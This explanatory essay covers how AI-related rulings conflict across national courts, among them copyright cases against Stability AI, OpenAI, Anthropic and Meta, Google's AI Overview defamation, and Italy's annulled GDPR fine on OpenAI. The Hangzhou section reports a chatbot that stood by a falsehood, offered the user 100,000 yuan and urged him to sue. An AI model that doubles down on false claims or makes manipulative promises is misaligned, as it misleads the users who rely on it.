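# Enforcing AI standards across borders when national courts disagree

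## Why a verdict in one country does not bind another

A company that operates in several countries is subject to each country's laws, and a ruling in its favour in one usually does not stop a court in another from judging the same conduct and reaching the opposite result. For example, an aircraft owned by the Spanish airline Swiftair and chartered by Air Algérie crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people on board. Spanish proceedings over the crash ended in a dismissal in 2016, according to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d'Air Algérie*. A Paris criminal court still convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter on 28 September 2026 and fined it €225,000, the maximum, as allAfrica reported in *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Each court applied its own country's law, and neither had authority over the other.

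The same can happen to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It typically has most of its staff and assets in one home state and customers in many others. Enforcing an AI standard across borders therefore depends in part on what a second authority is allowed to do after a first has cleared the company.

### What "cleared" can mean

People say that a court "cleared" a defendant when a case ends in the defendant's favour, but cases end that way for quite different reasons:

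- **Acquittal.** A criminal court tries the charge and does not find it proved.
- **Dismissal on the merits.** A court hears a civil claim, or a regulator's case, and rejects it.
- **Discontinuance.** A prosecutor or investigating judge drops the case before trial, often for lack of evidence.
- **No jurisdiction.** A court finds that the authority had no power over the defendant or the subject, and never reaches the conduct at all.

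How the first case ended matters when a second authority considers the same conduct. If the first court found only that a regulator lacked jurisdiction, a regulator that does have jurisdiction can proceed without contradicting that ruling. A decision to discontinue a case is often provisional. Even an acquittal depends on the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be before finding a breach. Criminal courts set that standard very high, so a body with a lower one can find a breach on the same evidence without implying that the criminal court was wrong.

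Spain "cleared" Swiftair only in a loose sense. eucrim's *Case C-701/23*, an entry in a database of EU criminal law, describes the Spanish order as a provisional dismissal concerning airline employees who had died. On that description, the order left open whether the company itself was guilty.

### Jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule for someone. France, for example, can make it a crime to cause a French citizen's death abroad through negligence. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to judge someone under the rule, as the Paris court judged Swiftair. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out the judgment, for instance by taking money from a bank account.

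States are fairly free to make rules that cover conduct abroad and to judge foreign companies under them, but they can mostly enforce those rules only on their own territory. International law forbids a state's officials to arrest people or seize property in another state without its permission, and courts commonly refuse to collect a foreign state's penalties. A state can therefore have the right to fine a foreign company and still be unable to collect the fine.

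To make a rule for someone, or to judge them, an authority needs some link to the person or the conduct. The usual grounds are these:

- **Territory.** A state punishes a killing on its own soil, whoever the victim was.
- **Effects.** A competition authority fines foreign manufacturers who agreed abroad to fix the prices that its own consumers pay.
- **Nationality.** A state prosecutes its citizens for crimes they commit abroad, or foreigners for crimes against its citizens.
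- **Consent.** An athlete who enters a competition accepts its anti-doping rules and the tribunal that applies them.
- **Treaty.** The EU's member states agreed by treaty that the European Commission may enforce competition rules against companies.

More than one ground for jurisdiction can apply to the same act, and international law has no agreed order of priority among them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gamble v. United States* (2019) gives the example of an American murdered in another country. The country where the murder happened has an interest in keeping the peace on its territory. The United States has an interest in protecting its nationals, and it has made killing an American abroad a federal crime. The court noted that customary international law allows this. Both states have a good claim to try the killer, and a trial in one does not remove the other's reason to hold its own.

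### Two rules of finality

Every legal system needs a point at which litigation stops. Under the rule of res judicata, a final judgment settles the matter between the parties, and the loser may not start the case again. Because the rule applies only to those parties, a regulator that took no part in a private lawsuit is not normally bound by the outcome.

Res judicata can prevent a case decided in one country from being brought again in another, but not dependably. Under two of the American Law Institute's "restatements", which summarise US law, foreign judgments generally preclude a second case in US courts. But according to The ALI Adviser's *Foreign Relations Fourth Cited by U.S. Supreme Court*, the Supreme Court observed in Gamble that several jurisdictions recognise foreign judgments as a matter of comity, meaning courtesy between legal systems rather than duty. Courts in those jurisdictions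 can therefore decline to recognise a foreign judgment.

In criminal cases, the rule against double jeopardy, or ne bis in idem, forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same conduct. Most of the world's states have accepted it in Article 14(7) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, which protects anyone "finally convicted or acquitted". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explains in its General Comment 32 that this protection applies only within a single state. If a civilian court acquits someone, a military or special tribunal in the same state may not try that person again for the same offence, but another state may. The Committee had already taken this view in *A.P. v. Italy*, a complaint from a man whom Italy convicted in the 1980s over a matter for which he had served a sentence in Switzerland.

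The same comment sets two further limits that matter for companies. New evidence can, in exceptional circumstances, justify resuming a trial after an acquittal. The rule also covers only criminal offences, so it does not apply to a disciplinary measure unless that measure amounts to a criminal sanction. An acquitted defendant can therefore be excluded from a sport or from a lender's contracts without having been tried twice in the Covenant's sense.

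The European Convention on Human Rights also bars double jeopardy, but only within a single state. Article 4 of Protocol No. 7 prohibits a second set of criminal proceedings "under the jurisdiction of the same State", as quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Non bis in idem* (2022). Dieter Krombach, a German doctor, tested that limit. His French stepdaughter, Kalinka Bamberski, died at his home in Germany in 1982. DW's *Court rejects German's double jeopardy appeal* reports that German authorities discontinued proceedings against him four times between 1982 and 1986 for lack of evidence, while France kept its own case open. A French court convicted him in his absence, but France could not carry out the sentence while he stayed in Germany. A French court could try him in person only after kidnappers acting for Kalinka's father took him over the border in 2009. It sentenced him for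 causing bodily harm that led to her death.

Krombach complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and lost in *Krombach contre la France* (2018). According to the press release reproduced in Statewatch's *The right not to be tried or punished twice*, the judges followed settled case law that the protocol does not prevent one state from prosecuting a person whom another state has finally acquitted or convicted. On that reading, even a full German acquittal would not have helped him in Strasbourg.

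### The separate-sovereigns rule

The Human Rights Committee and the Strasbourg court were interpreting treaties, but the US Supreme Court gave a reason of principle in a purely domestic case. In November 2015 a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, stopped Terance Gamble over a damaged headlight and found a loaded pistol in his car. Because Gamble had a robbery conviction, both Alabama and federal law forbade him to have it. He pleaded guilty in state court, and federal prosecutors then charged him for the same possession.

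The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids putting anyone twice in jeopardy "for the same offence". The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless let a second prosecution stand, by seven votes to two. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, reasoned that an offence is the breach of a law, and a law belongs to the sovereign that made it. One act that breaks the laws of two sovereigns is therefore two offences. On this view, the second trial falls outside the double jeopardy rule rather than being an exception to it. Alito added that the two sovereigns can have different interests in prosecuting the same act. For example, someone who assaults a federal marshal obstructs the federal courts and also disturbs the peace of the state where the assault happens.

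In Gamble v. United States, Justice Alito reasoned that if only one sovereign could prosecute an act, no American court could try conduct that a foreign court had already tried. The United States might want its own trial because it doubted the competence or honesty of the foreign legal system, or because it had security or trade interests that the foreign trial did not protect. No foreign verdict was before the Court, so these remarks were illustrative, but they follow directly from its definition of an offence. According to commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal analysis, the ruling may have significant implications for companies as well as for people like Gamble.

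Dissenting in *Gamble v. United States*, Gorsuch (2019) called the dual-sovereignty doctrine a "colossal exception" to an ancient rule and objected that a free society does not let its government retry a person "until it's happy with the result". Gamble relied on early English authorities to argue that the common law had honoured verdicts from other sovereigns, but the majority found those reports too confused to outweigh 170 years of American precedent.

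Gorsuch's objection is strongest between Alabama and the federal government, where the same citizens live under both governments and one constitution. It is weaker between separate countries, because if Germany drops a case and France then prosecutes, that is France's first attempt. The objection regains force if the two countries coordinate, with one waiting to see how the other's trial turns out.

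### The exception inside the European Union

The EU's member states have given up much of this freedom towards one another. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects anyone finally acquitted or convicted anywhere in the Union from being tried again for the same offence. Article 54 of the Convention implementing the Schengen Agreement, the treaty that removed border checks, similarly bars participating states from prosecuting a person for the same acts once another participating state has finally disposed of the trial. Any sentence must have been enforced, be in the process of being enforced or no longer be enforceable. EU states have agreed to trust each other's courts in most circumstances, whereas the US Supreme Court wanted to keep the option of doubting a foreign court.

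Article 54 also refers to "the same acts" rather than the same offence, which removes the step that decided Gamble. In MSIG, decided on 11 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a member of a terrorist association whom France had convicted of involvement in it and whom Spain was prosecuting for terrorist acts. Spanish courts disagreed about whether this was a second prosecution for the same thing. The Court of Justice answered that "the same acts" refers only to the nature of the acts, so it does not matter if two states classify them differently in law. The facts must still match. In September 2023 the same court saw no apparent obstacle to an arrest warrant over a pyramid scheme run in Spain and Portugal, because the facts behind the convictions did not seem to be identical, as Agence Europe reported.

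Much then depends on what counts as "finally disposed of". The case-law survey by Eurojust (2024), the EU agency through which prosecutors cooperate, includes two rulings on this point. In *M.* (2014) the Court of Justice treated a Belgian court's refusal to send a case to trial as final, because only new facts or evidence could reopen it. In *Kossowski* (2016) it ruled that a Polish prosecutor's decision to close a case without a detailed investigation was not final. A decision to drop a case can therefore protect a defendant across the EU, but only if the authorities first examined the evidence properly.

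Swiftair tried to use this exception but never got a full answer. The Paris court asked the Court of Justice whether the Spanish order barred the French trial. According to ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims*, the Court of Justice dismissed the request as inadmissible on 3 April 2025, which left Paris free to ask again. French judges declined, saying the Spanish case had "no concrete link" to EU law. In Modern Ghana's *Trial opens at Paris court over 2014 fatal crash of Air Algérie*, Swiftair's lawyers complained that the question was "left hanging", and they seem to be right.

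The protection is even weaker outside the European Union. In October 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not extradite a non-EU national to a third country for acts that another member state has already punished, Agence Europe reported. The ruling shields the person from extradition while they stay in the EU, but it does not stop the third country from holding a trial.

### Appeal courts, foreign courts and international bodies

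An appeal court belongs to the same legal system as the court below and can replace its verdict, so only one result stands. That is why the UN Human Rights Committee does not consider it double jeopardy when a higher court quashes a conviction and orders a retrial. A foreign court cannot replace another country's verdict, so Spain's order about the crash is as valid in Spain after the Paris conviction as it was before.

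An international body gets its powers from a treaty, a UN resolution or contracts that span several countries, not from one state's law. It usually cannot overturn a national verdict, and often does not need to, because it is deciding a different question, such as whether a firm may bid for contracts or whether a state has kept its promises. The Strasbourg court could have found France in breach of the Convention, but it had no power to acquit Krombach. Some international bodies must respect national trials. The International Criminal Court's treaty, for example, bars it from retrying people whom national courts have tried for the same conduct, unless the trial was a sham. Some international bodies, such as the European Commission, are supranational, meaning that their decisions bind companies directly rather than through a national government.

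After a national court or prosecutor has cleared someone, how far any of these authorities can take a case depends on six questions. The answers are fairly clear for Swiftair in Paris.

1. **Where does the power come from?** From French criminal law, which reaches some offences committed abroad against French victims. Fifty-four of the dead were French.
2. **What weight does the national verdict get?** Not enough to prevent a conviction. The defence relied on the Spanish dismissal and lost.
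3. **What is the standard of proof?** The criminal one. The court found that failings in crew training had contributed to the crash with certainty.
4. **What is the sanction?** A fine of €225,000.
5. **Who carries it out?** The French authorities, who would need Spain's help to reach assets held there.
6. **Who can review it?** A French appeal court. After the judgment Swiftair did not say whether it would appeal, according to Sahel Intelligence.

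## AI companies judged differently in London, Munich and San Francisco

On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an AI image generator contains no copies of the photographs its developer used to train it. A week later a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's language models contain copies of song lyrics. No higher court has authority over both courts, so both rulings can stand.

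Swiftair faced two courts over the same act, but none of the companies in these cases did. Still, developers tend to offer one model in many countries, so it matters to them whether the model itself counts as a copy. If it does, bringing the model into a country can infringe copyright there, wherever it was trained. If it does not, a rights holder has to sue where the developer trained the model, or over what the model produces.

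### Photographs in London, song lyrics in Munich

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's most direct complaint was that Stability had copied its photographs during training. UK copyright law covers only copying done in the UK, and by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The judge noted evidence that Stability had used Getty's works, probably in the United States, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

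Getty fell back on a claim of secondary infringement. UK law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty argued Stable Diffusion's model weights were such an article, because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model produces.

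The judge agreed that an "article" can be intangible, that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them, and that Stability would have had reason to know about any infringement. But the secondary infringement claim failed because she did not consider the weights a copy. She found that they stored none of Getty's works and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the only infringement she found was limited, historic trade mark infringement in images from early versions of the model. In May 2026 Hogan Lovells still listed an appeal as pending.

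In Munich, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. Conventus Law's *Germany* identifies the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

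OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows automated copying of works for analysis. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble training data, but not training the model. It treated both the memorised lyrics inside the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as reproductions. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce the lyrics in recognisable form, according to a summary by CMS, a law firm that tracks AI cases.

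Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the original authors. It was a first-instance judgment, so OpenAI could appeal.

The two rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics nearly intact. Getty had dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs, and the judge found that the weights had never held its pictures, so she did not have to decide what follows when a model can reproduce a particular work on request. With evidence like GEMA's, she might have found a copy too.

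The law also seems to differ, though it is hard to judge by how much. The London judge asked whether the weights store a work, while the Munich court asked whether someone can get the work back out. For a memorised song, the two tests may well give the same answer. They could give different answers for a model that reproduces a work only with elaborate prompting, but neither court had to decide such a case.

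### Two San Francisco judges on fair use

American courts instead apply the doctrine of fair use, which makes copying without permission lawful if it is fair. Fairness depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A court can therefore accept that a developer made copies and still find for the developer. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco did so within two days of each other, for conflicting reasons.

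In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered a claim by three authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. He assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the books, the point disputed in London and Munich. He still ruled that the training was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But he refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library, and sent that part of the case towards trial.

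Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a claim by thirteen authors over the Llama models. He said he was ruling on a weak record and not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. He thought training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works and reduce demand for the originals, but the authors had offered almost no evidence of this. Chhabria criticised Alsup for dismissing the same concern by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers.

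Anthropic and Meta both won on training, but an author with good evidence of lost sales could win under Chhabria's reasoning and lose under Alsup's. Neither judge decided whether a chatbot's answers infringe copyright, because the authors suing Anthropic did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, and Meta's model could not reproduce more than tiny fragments of the books. Chhabria's judgment applied only to the thirteen authors who sued Meta, and it did not resolve a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

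This is the only disagreement across the three cities that a higher court can settle. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit hears appeals from both judges, and the US Supreme Court can review its decisions.

### False statements in Munich and Hangzhou

Courts have also disagreed about who is responsible when an AI system produces a falsehood. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" brought up an AI Overview, a summary that Google displays with its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview answered "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had mixed in information about other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning unrelated to the publisher.

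The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They then used its online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. They went to court, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court that had decided the GEMA case granted most of what they asked for (LG München I, 2026).

Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and that it had to act only once someone pointed out an obvious violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google's AI had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that limiting Google's responsibility to obvious violations would leave a gap in protection, because the publisher could not sue the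 owners of the linked pages for something they had never written, and Google was the only possible defendant.

Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that an overview nobody could rely on would be of little use. Its interim injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused two of the requested prohibitions, one of them because the companies had not disproved a claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*.

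The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result for a chatbot. On 29 June 2025, according to the newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), a user asked an AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after he supplied information from the university's website. It then recommended that he sue in Hangzhou, and he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

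The court dismissed the claim on the merits, and neither side appealed. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, dates the dismissal to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a court announcement from 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect, so the dismissal very likely came earlier.

As CTILS describes the reasoning, the court classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to show that the company was at fault. Chinese rules require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The company had used safeguards common in the industry and placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. The user had also suffered no actual harm. As for the promised 100,000 yuan,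 an AI system has no legal personality under Chinese law and cannot make a promise, and nothing suggested that the company had meant to promise the money.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich companies wanted Google to stop damaging their reputation, which a German court can order without finding fault. The Chinese user wanted damages for being misled, and such a claim generally requires fault under German law too. The Hangzhou court also did not consider what a business could demand if a chatbot called it a fraud.

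The clearest legal difference concerns warnings, which helped to clear the Chinese company, whereas the Munich court gave little weight to what users supposedly know about AI. A Georgia court in the United States was closer to the Hangzhou court when it rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist, who did not publish it. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice by OpenAI. The outcome again depended on fault, which American defamation law requires but which a German claimant seeking an injunction does not have to prove.

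### References to the EU Court of Justice

National courts in the European Union can get a common answer on EU law through a preliminary reference. A court pauses its case, asks the Court of Justice how to interpret an EU rule, and then applies the answer to the facts. Other courts in the Union must follow the same interpretation. Lower courts may refer a question, but courts of last instance generally must if the answer is unclear and they need it to decide the case. The parties can suggest a reference but cannot make one.

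Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the Munich court saw no need to refer the GEMA case to the Court of Justice. A Budapest court did refer *Like Company v. Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court asked whether training involves reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and whether a chatbot's answers can infringe press publishers' rights.

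The Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026. Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge asked about memorisation, Google's lawyer acknowledged that it could not be ruled out completely but saw no evidence of it in this case. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception would in principle allow such training if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder had not opted out.

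Most of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch an article from the web and use it to answer a question. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar would find infringement if the article's form of expression remains so recognisable in the answer that the user no longer needs the original. A paraphrase can still infringe, but the bare facts of a news story are free to use. A provider that bypasses a paywall would also lose the exception for temporary copies. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. Google did not appear to have infringed under these tests, though the Budapest court would have to decide that.

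Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule "in the coming months". If the judges follow Szpunar, the central question of the GEMA case will stay open at EU level, though a German appeal court could refer it to the Court of Justice. His remark on training is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's narrow reading of the exception, although he was not dealing with a model that had been shown to memorise a text.

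This procedure cannot resolve differences between the London and Munich courts, because UK courts lost the power to refer such cases when the Brexit transition ended in 2020. It is also of limited use for defamation. The Munich court applied German law to the AI Overviews because the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies excludes personality rights, and it found nothing in the EU AI Act that displaced the German rules. But it refused to limit its injunction to Germany, noting that other member states recognise such judgments. A German ruling can therefore have effect in Hungary even though a Hungarian court might have decided differently.

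### Disputes between states

Beyond the European Union, two treaties, the Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, set minimum standards for copyright. Only governments can bring disputes under either treaty. Article 33 of the Berne Convention lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice unless either has opted out, but no state is known to have brought such a case. Under TRIPS, WTO members can bring disputes to a WTO panel.

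A rights holder therefore has to persuade a government to act, and the case then concerns another state's law rather than a company's conduct. Irish songwriters did this in the late 1990s, when their collecting society complained that US law let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The European Communities took the matter to the WTO, and in 2000 a panel found that part of the US exemption breached TRIPS. The United States left the exemption in place and agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years. No bar or shop had to pay anything as a result. If a government challenged American fair use in the same way, Anthropic and Meta would not be parties, and a ruling against the United States would not reopen the judgments in their favour.

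### What developers have done

Without a common court, developers deal with each country's claims separately. Where they train can matter a great deal, since Getty lost its main claim because Stability had not trained its model in Britain. Nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that Stability chose the location to avoid such a claim. Training abroad would offer less protection in Munich, because the court there also treated lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as infringing reproductions.

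A developer can also change the product. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty had relied on, and Getty then dropped its claim about outputs, according to Society for Computers and Law's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Google's overviews about the Munich publisher had also changed by the time of the judgment, and warned against confusing it with a dubious company. LG München I still issued the injunction, because Google had given no binding undertaking backed by a penalty and the court could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the old claims again.

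After Alsup's ruling on the pirated library, Anthropic faced a trial that could have ended in enormous damages. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. The agreement released claims over Anthropic's past conduct but not over anything its models might produce, and it ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's view of fair use.

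## Regulators that lost in court: OpenAI in Rome and Clearview AI in London

In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT. In October 2023 a London tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine on Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces. Both decided only that the regulator had no power to impose the fine, not whether the company had broken the law. A higher tribunal has since reversed the London ruling.

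The Italian regulator applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the British one applied both the GDPR and the near-copy that the UK kept after Brexit. Both laws cover a company with no office in Europe if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The jurisdiction to prescribe is therefore very wide, but it is harder to determine which authority may judge a foreign company, and harder still to collect a fine from one.

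### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The Garante opened an investigation and on 30 March provisionally banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

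On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, let people object to this use even if they had never used ChatGPT, and introduce an age check. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. Another condition required an information campaign across the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante in advance. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers, and the Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it.

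In its final decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach, had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had published an inadequate privacy policy. It also found that OpenAI had lacked a system to verify users' ages and had failed to run the required campaign. Besides the fine, it ordered a new six-month campaign.

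OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company considered the fine excessive and far higher than its Italian revenue at the time. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million from a leading bank or insurer, payable on first demand. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May, so the Garante could expect to collect the money if it won.

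### How the GDPR chooses an authority

Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, and Article 55 of the GDPR gives it power to act on its own territory. If a company has no establishment in the Union, every authority whose residents are affected can act separately. If it has one, Article 56 creates a "one-stop shop", in which the authority in the country of the company's main or only establishment becomes the lead authority for cross-border processing. Cross-border processing is, broadly, the use of personal data that affects people in several member states.

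Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates and must send the other authorities a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them objects, the draft binds them all. If one does, the lead authority can either revise the draft, which gives the others two more weeks to object, or reject the objection and refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit.

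The Board settles the dispute under Article 65. It normally decides by a two-thirds majority within a month, and can take another month if the case is complex. Its decision binds the authorities, and the lead authority must base its final decision to the company on it. The Board can also decide which authority is competent for a company's main establishment if the authorities disagree.

Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, without waiting for the lead authority. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for a binding decision. In 2023, the authority in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them, then obtained a Board decision requiring the Irish authority to impose a ban across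 the European Economic Area.

### The Court of Rome's reasoning

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had started sanction proceedings, but it did not issue its final decision until almost nine months later.

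In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge accepted that the Garante had opened those proceedings lawfully, but held that it should have transferred them to Ireland once the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary. She annulled the whole decision on that ground, so she did not examine OpenAI's other nine. Her judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models and whether the fine was too high.

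The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment during a case. The judge relied on the Board's 2019 opinion. Under that opinion, a company that creates a main establishment during proceedings benefits from the one-stop shop, and pending cases move to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion does not have the force of EU legislation, but she considered it an authoritative guide.

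The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements. It had sent the continuing matters to Ireland and kept those it considered complete before February 2024, such as the failure to report the breach. The judge pointed out that the Board had said the problem arose "mainly" with continuing infringements, which did not exclude completed ones. She also thought a court should be able to settle competence before it looks at the merits. Under the Garante's approach, a court would first have to examine each infringement to decide whether it was over, and several authorities could end up handling parts of one case.

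She added that other authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland, and that none of the exceptions applied. The matter also affected people outside Italy, the Garante's decision was not an urgent provisional measure, and the Irish authority had not declined the case.

Her concern for certainty is reasonable, but she relied heavily on the word "mainly". Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) objects that the judgment removes Italy's power without showing that Ireland ever gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and some of the alleged breaches ended before OpenAI had one in Ireland. No authority can punish those breaches if Ireland can't either.

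People in Ireland could also use ChatGPT at the time, and the Irish authority, like any other national authority, could protect them under Article 55. Christakis and Monga therefore go a little too far when they write that Ireland had no connection to the conduct. It is doubtful, though, whether the Irish authority can now punish completed breaches that affected people in Italy. The judge could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret Article 56 but, as a first-instance judge, she did not have to.

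### Who can still act against OpenAI

The Irish authority is the obvious candidate to deal with the alleged infringements, and ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that it now will. Ne bis in idem, the rule against double jeopardy, should not prevent this. In a case about a cartel of PVC manufacturers, the Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that an authority may resume proceedings after a court has annulled its decision on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance. The same logic should apply when a court has ruled only on competence and a different authority takes up the case.

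The Garante could act again if Ireland declined the case, though it might run out of time. Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR* (2026) puts the outer limit for the Garante's sanctions at five years, and ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The first proceedings may have interrupted the five-year period. Article 66 is meant for urgent protection, so it is of little use against conduct that ended years ago. Individuals can still sue OpenAI for damages under the GDPR in the courts of the country where they live, whichever authority is in charge.

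So far no other regulator seems to have fined OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany looked into ChatGPT, but by March 2026 only the Garante had published a final decision about the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). No Irish decision is known to have followed.

It is also unclear whether the Garante appealed. It could appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione (PPC Land, 2026). In November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment, but that is only weak evidence that there was no appeal. An appeal would matter beyond Italy because the Cassazione, as a court of last instance, would generally have to refer the question about Article 56 to the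 Court of Justice.

The Garante can still fine companies that have no EU establishment. On 3 July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, for failings that included unclear privacy notices. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* (2026) explains that the company had no EU office but was subject to the GDPR because it offered its service to people in Italy, in Italian. Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori* (2026) reports that the Garante fined the company €158,000 and gave it 120 days to comply.

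Under the Rome court's reasoning, Character Technologies could have ended Italy's jurisdiction over the case by getting a genuine EU establishment recognised before 3 July. Christakis and Monga make the same point about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating without a lead authority. If DeepSeek set up in one member state a month before the first authority issued a fine, all the pending cases would have to move there. A letterbox office would not be enough, because the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements. But a developer that already plans to open a European office has good reason to do so before a regulator finishes its case.

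### What the Board can make Ireland do

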